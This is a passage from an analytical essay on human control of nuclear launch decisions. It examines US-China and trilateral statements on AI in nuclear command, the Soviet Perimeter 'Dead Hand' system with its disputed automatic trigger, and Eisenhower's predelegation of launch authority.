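The Lima sentence is narrower than the American review because it leaves out the steps before and after the decision. The two leaders also said that military artificial intelligence should be developed prudently and responsibly, and only that statement might apply to software used in those steps. China could have sincerely agreed to the Lima sentence while rejecting the Pentagon's longer wording, and a future American administration could do the same.

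The two governments did not define human control, and this omission matters most for a commitment device. Suppose a president switches on a machine in peacetime and programs it to fire if ten nuclear explosions occur on American soil and nobody in Washington answers. The decision to use nuclear weapons could be the launch itself, which no person orders, or the president's earlier choice of the rule, which the machine carries out. Most readers would take the Lima sentence to mean the launch, but a government that wanted such a machine could argue that it means the earlier choice.

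Semi-automatic retaliation, predelegation and launch on warning raise no such difficulty, since all three satisfy the sentence on either view.

The two sides also did not agree on any means of verification. Neither offered to show the other how an order passes from its leader to its missiles, or to let anyone inspect the software involved. Sullivan said "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had any assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry out what the leaders had discussed.

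Even so, the Lima statement is somewhat better evidence than a government's unilateral promise, because each leader made it directly to the adversary an automatic threat would have to frighten. Either leader could have contradicted it with a private warning, but that would have been an odd way to build credibility. Like the American promise of 2022, the statement is much weaker evidence against a secret system meant to guarantee retaliation.

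### Two years without follow-up

The United States and China held no official talks on artificial intelligence for about two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, counted the Geneva meeting of May 2024 as the last official dialogue before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, thought such a long gap remarkable for the two leading powers in the field. The Lima sentence came half a year after Geneva, so officials had no standing forum on artificial intelligence where they could clarify its meaning.

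Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new AI dialogue. China's foreign ministry announced it before the White House formally did, though Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already more or less confirmed it in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

Xi came to Washington in late September. Just before their meeting, Trump wrote on social media that "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for artificial intelligence (AI), would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China's position was the same. At the White House, Xi called for AI development to stay "always under human control", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). During the talks, he said the two sides should maintain human control over the technology,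 according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026).

In Lima the leaders affirmed human control over one decision, the use of nuclear weapons. Xi's remarks in Washington use almost the same words, but they concern human control over a technology, artificial intelligence, so they do not renew that pledge. An American official told the *Los Angeles Times* that the remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. A government could keep artificial intelligence under control in this sense and still connect a simple machine to its missiles.

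The agreements from the visit did not mention nuclear command. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) listed a dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence, with a round due in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in its fact sheet and reported that the leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese release used "artificial intelligence". Since the two governments published different names for the same forum, outsiders should be careful with any agreement that only one of them reports.

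Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. As far as his public remarks show, his reluctance to accept limits had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But a government with that view may still avoid a joint text on artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons for fear that it will lead to other limits on artificial intelligence.

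### The text that officials discussed before Shenzhen

On 11 November 2026, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the United States, Russia and China were discussing limits on artificial intelligence in nuclear command. Trump, Putin and Xi expected to meet the following week in Shenzhen, where China was hosting that year's summit of Pacific economies. News outlets in at least five countries repeated the story, but all relied on the Hong Kong paper and its unnamed sources, so their reports add detail but do not confirm the story.

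The United States, Russia and China held talks aimed at an agreement to control the use of artificial intelligence in the nuclear sphere, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026). Officials had set aside the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons as too divisive. They also discussed a joint statement against nuclear war. Vesti's *Россия, США и Китай обсуждают контроль над ИИ в сфере ядерных вооружений*, from Russian state media, also mentioned a ban on cyberattacks that use artificial intelligence against nuclear command and communications as a possible topic.

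The sources presented limits on artificial intelligence as easy to agree on. RBC-Ukraine's *Україну відсунуть на другий план?* relayed one source's comment to the newspaper that the issue did not require a radical change in any of the three countries' policies. Segye Ilbo's *‘AI핵무기’ 주요 의제로…미·중·러, APEC서 공동성명 조율 중* reported that experts also said such an outcome would burden none of them much. If that was accurate, none of the three had an automatic launch system that it valued and thought the text would forbid. But the sources may have known little about secret weapons programmes, and officials who want a summit to go ahead have a reason to call its agenda easy.

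The number of weapons was the hard issue. The United States wanted to discuss limits on all three countries' arsenals. China resisted because its arsenal is much smaller, and offered talks on nuclear transparency instead. When Trump described his plans to reporters on 8 November, he spoke of "denuclearisation" and the war in Iran, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中俄美据报争取在APEC会谈前 敲定核武领域AI议程*. He doesn't seem to have mentioned artificial intelligence in nuclear command.

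Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, wrote that Russia was more cautious about formal restrictions on nuclear command because they could limit its freedom of action. The claim deserves little weight because the site drew on other outlets' reporting and named no Russian official for it. The stated motive also fits poorly with using automation as a commitment device. A state that values its freedom of action might object to outside limits on nuclear command for many reasons, but it would give up a great deal of that freedom by handing the launch decision to a machine.

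### The Shenzhen declaration

The three leaders met on 19 November for more than an hour and issued a declaration with four numbered points. Xinhua published the full text in *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They mentioned neither artificial intelligence nor human control.

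Officials had reportedly discussed two texts, one against nuclear war and one on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, but only the first reached the declaration. Nobody has publicly explained why. One of the three states may have objected, the leaders may have run out of time, or officials may have saved the subject for the promised dialogue. RBC-Ukraine cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that China wanted a tightly regulated summit with prepared statements, while Trump's staff wanted the leaders to talk more freely. Such a disagreement would make it hard to settle the wording of a technical clause in a week.

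In 2023 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a pledge on artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons was coming at the Woodside meeting, but none came until a year later. Its 2026 story followed the same course, at least as far as Shenzhen. Both reports may have described real negotiations, but the first case shows that states can fail to make a pledge at one summit and make it at the next without any visible change in their nuclear forces.

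The three governments did not insist on precise and enforceable commitments in Shenzhen. They gave no date for their dialogue on nuclear risk and did not mention talks on reducing arsenals. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but told the paper that "we need much more than rhetoric".

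China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a mechanism for communicating in a crisis, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. Any of these channels could be used to discuss human control, although neither man is on record as suggesting it.

### What Bessent said afterwards

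Trump and Xi also met separately that day, and two accounts differ on what they agreed about AI. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua did not report any agreement about weapons.

Bessent went further the next day, saying in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China and had helped to set up the dialogue on artificial intelligence, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on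 AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so he was well placed to know what the leaders had said.

If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers every major military operation, which surely includes a nuclear strike. It is also looser, because the leaders in Lima spoke of human control over a decision, while Bessent spoke of a human being "involved" and referred in the same interview to "military decisions that SI makes". A person can be involved in a machine's decision by supplying its data or confirming that it is switched on, and the many people involved in Kahn's doomsday machine would all have done their part before the war began.

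The evidence for the understanding also comes from an interview in which Bessent spoke for one side, and the Chinese account omits the point. He may still be right, because summaries of this kind leave out a lot. At Lima, however, both governments included the sentence in their published summaries.

| Occasion | Who agreed | Wording on people and machines | Nuclear weapons named? |
|---|---|---|---|
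| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in both governments' summaries | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Washington, September 2026 | Xi's own remarks, not among the agreed outcomes | Artificial intelligence should stay under human control | No |
| Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi, on Bessent's account only | A person involved in any major military operation | No |
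| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | Trump, Xi and Putin | None | Yes, but only on nuclear war in general |

Trump said that week that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for artificial intelligence were good. But Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that he also told the Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology and would not allow it. The two remarks are compatible if he accepts understandings between leaders but rejects rules that an international body could apply. That would also help explain why a sentence on human control came up in conversation with Xi but did not appear in a published text.

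### Did anyone refuse in order to keep a machine?

The two explanations for refusing a text predict different objections. A government that wanted to keep automatic retaliation possible should object most to a clear sentence about the launch decision, but could accept vaguer language about responsible use. A government that disliked vague and unverifiable limits should accept a short sentence about launch, object to broad wording about every critical action before and after it, and ask for definitions or inspection.

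China's conduct in 2024 counts against the first explanation. It affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the statement that a government planning to automate launches would most want to avoid. If China had such plans and was willing to lie about them, it would have had little reason to refuse the Seoul text earlier that year, since it could have endorsed that dishonestly too.

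The second explanation is better, but China agreed to the Lima sentence even though it is vague and nobody can verify it. Perhaps China disliked the breadth of the Seoul text, or the forum. At a large summit, a state signs language that other governments drafted, whereas in Lima China could negotiate every word with the country whose nuclear forces worried it most. China may also have wanted something in return from Washington, which it could not get by signing a text with dozens of other states. The evidence is too thin to choose among these explanations, but none of them assumes that China wanted to automate its weapons.

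China's refusal to negotiate over its arsenal is a separate matter, because a promise that people will decide whether to launch would not reduce the number of Chinese warheads. China says that the United States and Russia must first cut their stockpiles, which exceed 5,000 warheads each, while its own, by Kang's figures, is somewhat above 600. In Lima, Sullivan also distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them, from efforts to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. China could still worry that talks about avoiding mistakes would turn into arms control talks.

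Russia is the hardest of the three to assess. It has not joined the United States and China in a statement like the one from Lima, and it has inherited the Perimeter system. These facts may be connected, but Russia could keep Perimeter and still affirm the Lima sentence if the system is semi-automatic, as most accounts say. Only the Bulgarian report hints that Russian officials blocked a similar sentence in Shenzhen. If they did, they might have been protecting something more automatic, or they might equally have wanted to avoid questions about a secret system that already complied.

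The United States has made the broadest promise of the three. It was reluctant in 2026 because its president opposed international limits on artificial intelligence in general. The day after Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent claimed credit on television for a promise of human involvement. A government trying to preserve a threat of automatic retaliation would not want its treasury secretary to do that.

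The absence of a clause on human control from a joint text shows very little about states' launch systems, because governments have recently failed to agree on other nuclear matters too, including principles they have held for decades. The treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a successor. That May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without a consensus document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House.

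Votes at the United Nations are similarly hard to interpret. A final vote in the General Assembly, such as the one on resolution 80/23 of December 2025 on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, covers the whole text. A state may vote against it because of a single paragraph, or because it does not want the Assembly to deal with nuclear forces at all. The vote count alone does not show whether a state had one of these motives or wanted to automate.

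Perry World House thinks some of the usual objections to limits on artificial intelligence are overstated. States want to keep their options open while a technology is new, and they fear that any agreement will soon be out of date. But armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. Commercial firms built much of the technology, so its standards and testing practices are partly public, and governments could refer to these in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes. This would help with questions such as how to test software that sorts warning data, but it would help less with the launch decision. To show that a person has to act before a missile leaves, a state would need to reveal part of its command network, which an attacker could use to cut that person off.

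Secrecy of this kind gives a state with an ordinary command system good reason to refuse inspection. It gives less reason to a state that relies on an automatic system to frighten its adversary, because that state would have to reveal part of the system anyway. Such a state would also gain from publicly refusing a human-control pledge and explaining why. Whatever their reasons, neither China, when it declined the Seoul text, nor the three leaders, when they left artificial intelligence out in Shenzhen, warned that a machine might fire.

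## The Soviet Perimeter system and Russia's newer weapons

Under Russia's published doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but the doctrine does not cover what happens if the president is dead. Soviet engineers began working on that problem in the 1970s and produced a command system called Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, which could pass a launch order to the missiles after an attack had killed the leadership in Moscow. Perimeter is the closest that any state is publicly known to have come to automatic retaliation.

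The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. Most public knowledge of it comes from retired officers and weapons designers who talked after the Soviet Union collapsed, and from the Western researchers and journalists who interviewed them. The accounts largely agree about the hardware but conflict on whether the final order would have come from a person or a sensor.

### From the General Staff to the missiles

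On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a *New York Times* column (Blair, 1993), identified the launches as a rehearsal for nuclear retaliation after the death of the Soviet leaders. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles and a Pentagon official, according to *The Independent*. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had corroborated key details.

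Thompson (2009), writing in *Wired* magazine, added an account of the tests that the system would run before a launch. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes that passage at length. Together, Blair and Thompson describe this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, sends an activation message to a radio station outside Moscow. The message carries part of the code that unlocks the missiles, so the station cannot order a launch before the message arrives.
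2. Sensors register signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. The equipment checks whether any link to the General Staff's war room still works. If one does, and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, on the assumption that somebody who could order a counterattack is still alive.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes directly to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal layers of command.
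5. The launch order goes out through a buried low-frequency antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away.
6. The command rockets take off automatically and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, transmitting the order to fire.
7. The nuclear missiles launch without any action by their own crews. Blair says that even the mobile missiles on trucks would fire this way.

In the 1984 rehearsal, the activation message came from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile, which then flew from its silo to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The rehearsal is good evidence that the rockets and radio links worked. It provides little evidence about step 4, because outside observers could not see whether an officer or a circuit had released the order.

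### Where people still acted

The first human decision is to activate the system. Blair assigns this decision to the General Staff, Thompson refers only to "the leaders", and neither makes clear whether the head of state had to approve. Either way, a bunker crew could not start a war on its own, since it would lack part of the code. This fits Russian practice more generally. Blair's *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control* calls tight central control a core value of Russian political and military culture, and says designers went to extraordinary lengths to build it into the command system.

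The second decision belongs to the people in the bunker. In Thompson's account, the person on duty, who might be a senior minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer, could decide whether to press the button. Blair gives the crew a smaller part, writing that a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest of the apparatus was totally automated.

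Both descriptions could be true of the same system. If the crew had orders to turn a key when a light came on, an engineer might call the procedure mechanical, but an officer could still prevent the launch by refusing to turn the key. The two accounts would then differ only on how freely the officer could refuse, which depends on training and orders that outsiders have not seen. By the definitions used so far, a system in which an officer can refuse is semi-automatic, however strong the pressure to obey.

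That pressure would have been severe. The officer would know that the General Staff had activated the system, that sensors had registered nuclear explosions and that nobody in Moscow was answering. An attacker who knew all this would probably expect most officers to launch. But the officer would also be the last safeguard against a mistaken launch caused by a faulty sensor and a broken cable.

Perimeter removed many other people from the launch chain. In a normal launch, crews at many sites have to carry out the order, and some might hesitate. The command rockets bypassed those crews, so the whole land-based force could depend on one bunker. A system can therefore keep a person in the loop while greatly reducing the number of people who could stop a war by refusing to act.

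### The trigger that designers wanted

Between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, a Pentagon contractor interviewed Soviet officers, officials and designers about how they had planned for nuclear war. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects the records. Four interviewees discussed a trigger that would launch the command rockets without anyone in a bunker. Two described it as a working part of the system, and two said the Soviet Union had never put it into service.

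Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired colonel-general, had been deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles, and responsible for their control systems. *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*, that study's volume of interview records, includes the account he gave in December 1992. He said that a system was in place that would launch all remaining missiles even if an attack had destroyed every command centre and every leader. According to him, a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it without anyone pushing a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was off and that the authorities would activate it only in a crisis.

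Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry, gave more detail six months later. He said the command rockets had two triggers. Leaders in Moscow would use the first if they decided to launch but had too little time for the normal procedure, and the rockets would then send the order. The second was the Dead Hand. The decision-maker in Moscow would lift a block on launching, and sensors linked to each command rocket would then fire it when they registered light, seismic shock, radiation or a change in air density. Kataev said the system was designed on the assumption that all the decision-makers would be dead by the time the rockets flew. His account also appears in *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, another copy of the interviews.

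Viktor Surikov, a missile designer with more than 30 years of experience, contradicted both men in September 1993. Hines and colleagues report that he said he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors. The head of his institute and the party secretary in charge of the arms industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". Surikov added that Akhromeev had acted on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin.

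The fourth witness, Andrian Danilevich, had advised the chief of the General Staff on military doctrine. According to the summary of his testimony in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), the Soviets explored automatic systems, judged them too dangerous and unreliable, and halted development. Danilevich worried that such a system could start an accidental nuclear war. Yet earlier in the same interview he had described a rocket that would signal the remaining weapons to fire after seismic readings showed a massive strike. He may have been describing an idea that the Soviets later abandoned, or hardware that they kept after deciding to drop the automatic trigger.

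### How to weigh the witnesses

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel, was another participant with direct knowledge. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), his superiors assigned him to perfect a troubled, "partially automatic" system, which entered combat duty in 1985. He later used computer models at a General Staff research centre to study how vulnerable command systems were. Thompson, who interviewed him in 2009, described a system with a person in the bunker.

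| Witness | Basis of knowledge | Was the final step automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| Yarynich | Helped to perfect the system before it entered service | Partly; Thompson, who interviewed him, describes a duty officer who decides |
| Korobushin | Responsible for the rocket forces' control systems | Yes, once the authorities had activated the system |
| Kataev | Party official who worked on strategic arms | Yes, once a leader had lifted the block |
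| Surikov | Says he led the design of the automatic trigger | No, the military leadership rejected it |
| Danilevich | Adviser to the chief of the General Staff | No, planners considered the idea too dangerous |
| Blair | Interviewed designers and operators | Almost entirely, with a small team for mechanical procedures |

The sharpest conflict is between Korobushin and Surikov, because Surikov says Korobushin advised against the device whose existence Korobushin later announced. One of them may have been wrong, or Korobushin may have wanted to impress an American visitor. They may also have been talking about different things. The Soviet Union could have rejected Surikov's trigger and still deployed the command rockets, the sensors and a bunker crew. In a one-hour interview, Korobushin might then have left out the crew because he thought of it as part of the machinery.

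This last explanation fits most of the evidence, including the rockets that every source describes, the rejection that Surikov and Danilevich report, and the partial automation in Yarynich's work. It does not fit Korobushin's remark that nobody would need to push a button, or Kataev's description of sensors that fired each rocket locally. The sensors Blair describes fed a central radio station instead. If Kataev was describing the deployed system, it was much closer to automatic retaliation than Thompson's account suggests.

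The interviewers preferred transcripts of taped conversations to summaries based on notes, but they had only notes for Korobushin, Kataev and Surikov. They had a tape for Danilevich, but one word is unclear where he seems to say that nobody had realised the idea. The interviewers usually tried to question people separately to keep them from influencing one another. But Kataev sat in on Korobushin's interview, so the two men who described an automatic trigger had heard each other on related matters before Kataev gave his own account.

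The dates do not settle the dispute either. According to the interview record, Akhromeev made his decision after he became chief of the General Staff in September 1984. The rehearsal took place that November, and the system went on duty in 1985. He could have decided before the rehearsal, between the rehearsal and deployment, or after deployment. A designer might remember the decision as a rejection, while his colleagues remember it as a late change to the plan.

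The Soviet Union seems more likely than not to have deployed Perimeter with a human crew and without the fully automatic trigger. The man who says he designed that trigger also says it was rejected, and he had little obvious reason to make that up. But the issue remains open, and Burr and Savranskaya note that Blair and the historian Steven Zaloga both believed the automatic trigger had become operational.

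### What is known of its present state

Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily on modernising the system to keep it on combat alert at all times. Korobushin had said ten months earlier that the system was off. Both statements could be true if "on combat alert" meant only that crews kept the equipment ready while the General Staff withheld the activation message.

In 2009 Thompson reported that the Dead Hand was still armed. He quoted Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian weapons, who called it "just another cog in the machine" and no longer central to Russian strategy. Danilevich had already given a reason for such a decline. He argued that better warning and missiles that could launch within seconds gave leaders time to assemble and decide, while mobile missiles and submarines provided a reserve that an attacker could hardly destroy.

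The normal chain of command still runs through people. A report on Russian nuclear command by the Institute for Security and Technology (2019) describes a control centre that manages the use of strategic nuclear forces as decided by the highest political and military leaders. Perimeter would matter only if that chain broke. Outsiders do not know what equipment it now uses, how its sensors are set, or what a duty officer may refuse to do. Newer computers could have changed any of these, even if the system is still called Perimeter.

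### Why Moscow built it

The Soviet military doubted that its forces could survive a first strike and respond. A. S. Kalashnikov, who had tested Soviet missiles and warheads, said communications were the country's weak point in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Surikov said that knowledgeable leaders did not trust the missiles, launch equipment and command links to survive an attack, so they preferred to strike first if war seemed certain. Burr and Savranskaya list command missiles among the improvements that political leaders later demanded to make retaliation a real option.

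American plans made the problem worse. When an interviewer asked Korobushin about Presidential Directive 59, an American policy that, in published accounts, included early strikes on Soviet leaders and command posts, he brought up the Dead Hand and said the policy would have been futile. Kataev thought the American Pershing II missiles in Europe could only have been meant to hit the leadership in Moscow, since they could not reach most Soviet missiles. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), David Hoffman, whose history of the period is titled *The Dead Hand*, also traced the system to fear of decapitation in the late 1970s.

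The command rockets were part of this plan for surviving an attack. Korobushin said that their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, against a little over 100 for ordinary missile silos. If the aim had been to frighten the United States, this extra protection would have been needed only if the Americans had known about it.

Another reason, according to Yarynich, was to relieve leaders of the need to fire on a doubtful warning. By Korobushin's figures, satellites would detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the Soviet military did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had measured its path, about 14 minutes before the first explosion. Leaders who then took 10 minutes to decide would have had less than three minutes to spare, because the order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites and the missiles took another 60 seconds to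 fire. A missile with a shorter flight could remove that margin.

Perimeter gave leaders another choice when a radar signal was ambiguous. Thompson explains that they could switch the system on and wait. If the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, they could stand the system down. If it was an attack, the explosions would confirm it, and Perimeter could retaliate even if the leaders had died. Yarynich told Thompson that the purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake."

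The value of waiting can be put into a simple formula. Let *w* be the leaders' estimate that a warning is real, and *r* the chance that their country could still retaliate if they waited and the warning was real. Assume that they consider starting a war by mistake exactly as bad as failing to retaliate, and that firing at once would make retaliation certain. They then do better to fire at once if

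*w* × (1 − *r*) > 1 − *w*, or *w* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

If *r* is 20%, leaders should fire once they think the warning is more than about 56% likely to be real. If Perimeter raises *r* to 90%, the threshold rises to about 91%. These figures are invented. Most leaders would presumably fear a mistaken war more than a failure to retaliate, which would raise both thresholds. The benefit depends only on what the Soviet leaders believe about *r*, so secrecy does not reduce it.

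Yarynich also said that Perimeter would "remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military", as quoted in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*. In the context of his other remarks, this means that the leaders could hold back because somebody else would be able to act after their deaths. That is nearly the opposite of a commitment device, though the remark could describe one if read alone.

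Yarynich had helped to build the system and was proud of it, so he had reason to describe it as a safeguard. Korobushin instead stressed the ability to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack, and said the Soviet Union had spent billions of roubles on that goal. A state can prepare both to launch quickly and to retaliate after its leaders are dead, so the existence of Perimeter does not prove that Soviet leaders would have waited. Still, both preparations address the danger that a first strike will leave nothing to fire back with, and neither addresses an adversary's doubt that Soviet leaders would want to fire back.

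The witnesses offer little support for commitment as a motive. Asked whether Soviet strategy had used the idea of deterrence, Korobushin said that the leadership might have, but that the military based its calculations on launching while an attack was under way. Burr and Savranskaya report, however, that by the late 1960s Soviet leaders accepted that nuclear forces should stop the United States from thinking it could attack without terrible consequences. The forces themselves, which the Americans could see and count, served that purpose.

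Danilevich's interviewer suggested that the Dead Hand had deterred the Americans because they knew it existed. Danilevich agreed that Moscow wanted to convey such a message, but his example was a public threat to answer even one American nuclear weapon with the whole Soviet arsenal, which he called propaganda. He said that if the United States had used one weapon, Soviet leaders would have met to discuss what to do. The Soviet government thus presented full retaliation as certain when it was not, while keeping secret the system that could have made part of the threat more certain.

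### Did later publicity turn it into a signal?

American intelligence watched the 1984 rehearsal, and by 1993 some American officials knew enough to corroborate parts of Blair's account. Soviet planners would have expected the United States to track a missile test. But they did not explain the test to the Americans, and without an explanation an observer would have seen only two launches on the same day.

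The people whom a threat would have had to persuade do not seem to have known about Perimeter. In *Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article reposted by Infowarrior, Thompson reports that he found former senior White House and State Department officials who had never heard of the system, and that he told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about it himself. Russian officials still refused to discuss it. As late as September 2009, *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost*, a post by the US-based Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, called the system "alleged".

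The early disclosures were also poor signals because no government was using the men who made them to tell Washington what would happen if it crossed a particular line. Korobushin had retired and spoke to a Pentagon contractor a year after the Soviet Union dissolved. Yarynich and Blair wanted the system publicized because they thought silence about it was dangerous. Blair used his column to argue that both countries should take their nuclear forces off alert and dismantle their doomsday systems.

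A serving Russian politician who mentions the Dead Hand during a quarrel with Washington comes closer to making a threat, because the remark has a known speaker, an audience and usually a grievance behind it. The politician reminds Americans that killing Russia's leaders might not prevent retaliation, which could be useful to Moscow if they had forgotten, but doesn't say whether the system is active, what would set it off or whether the Kremlin could stop it. Russian politicians can use the phrase to frighten people without any change in how Russia controls its weapons, as Khrushchev could with his talk of rockets that would "fly automatically".

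Russia would give much stronger evidence of commitment if it announced during a crisis that it had activated Perimeter and showed that its leaders could no longer cancel it. A remark on social media carries almost no risk, because the speaker can say something different the next day.

### Perimeter against the four tests

Perimeter probably fails the first test, whether a machine decides to use force, but the answer depends largely on one detail of the design about which the best-placed witnesses disagree. If the bunker crew could refuse, a person made the final decision. If Kataev's account is right, a machine made it after a leader had removed the block, and the system passes.

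Perimeter fails the second test, which is whether the state built the system to change an adversary's beliefs. The testimony suggests that the motives were survival and relieving pressure on leaders. It contains no sign that Perimeter was meant to answer American doubts about Soviet resolve, and neither Korobushin nor Surikov mentioned a plan to announce the system later. Memories can be selective after a decade, and Soviet planning documents could change this judgement.

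Perimeter also fails the third test, at least for the Soviet period, because Moscow did not tell its adversary what would set the system off. A rough description has been public since 1993. This gives Russia some deterrent benefit it did not plan for, but Russia has not confirmed the details that a precise threat would need.

The fourth test is whether the arrangement is hard to reverse. Leaders could decline to activate Perimeter, or activate it and later deactivate it. In Thompson's account, it would even shut itself off if the links to the General Staff survived and no further attack followed. It became irreversible for the leaders only once they were dead or cut off, when they could no longer back down anyway.

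Even the fully automatic version would therefore have made a weak commitment device. Surikov designed his trigger for leaders who were dead or unable to communicate, so a living leader who feared escalation could still have backed down. The sensors also responded to nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the threat to retaliate for those was already fairly credible. No version the witnesses describe would have fired because NATO had sent tanks into East Germany or another state had helped a country Moscow had invaded. Using a machine to make threats to respond to such acts credible would have required a different trigger and a system that acted against the wishes of living leaders who could still communicate.

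### Weapons that guide themselves

Two newer Russian weapons often appear in discussions of automated nuclear war. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo, or underwater drone, that can carry a nuclear warhead over very long distances. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Both have to steer themselves for a long time after launch, and could approach their targets by routes that missile defences cover poorly.

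A person still decides whether to fire Russia's newer weapons, as with other weapons that steer themselves after launch. Their main strategic attraction is that defences could not easily stop them. This makes a retaliatory strike more likely to reach its target, but it does not make an adversary any surer that Russia would order one.

A slow weapon could create a commitment in another way. If a state launched a weapon that needed many hours to arrive and that it could not recall, and announced the launch, it could not back down during those hours. A person would make that commitment by ordering the launch, which would itself be an act of war. If the weapon could receive a recall signal, the state could still back down until the last moment.

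## Who can order a launch in the American and Chinese systems

The Soviet Union built Perimeter because its leaders feared that a first strike would kill everyone who could order retaliation. American leaders had worried about the same thing about twenty years earlier, and Chinese leaders have reason to worry about it now. The United States gave launch authority to a few senior commanders and built radio links designed to survive an attack. China appears to be preparing to fire its missiles before an attack can reach them. A person still gives the launch order in both countries, as far as the public evidence shows.

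### Eisenhower's secret instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower began delegating authority to use nuclear weapons in late 1956, when he authorised air defence forces in advance to use them against bombers attacking American territory. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of Strategic Air Command (which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles), American forces in Europe and the Atlantic Command. The National Security Archive, a documentation centre in Washington, gives this chronology in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), which summarises records it had asked the government to declassify.

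A commander could retaliate only after confirming, through procedures that the president had approved, that a nuclear attack on the United States had happened. He also had to be unable to reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. Censors have removed the passage on what he could do next. His authority lasted only until he could contact the president or a successor, as Burr (2001) explains in an edition of the instructions.

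The Atlantic commander had to warn the crews of his retaliatory forces that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. Under an early draft of the authorization to use nuclear weapons, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, the commander could use only as many weapons as he needed, and only against military targets, and had to report to the president at once.

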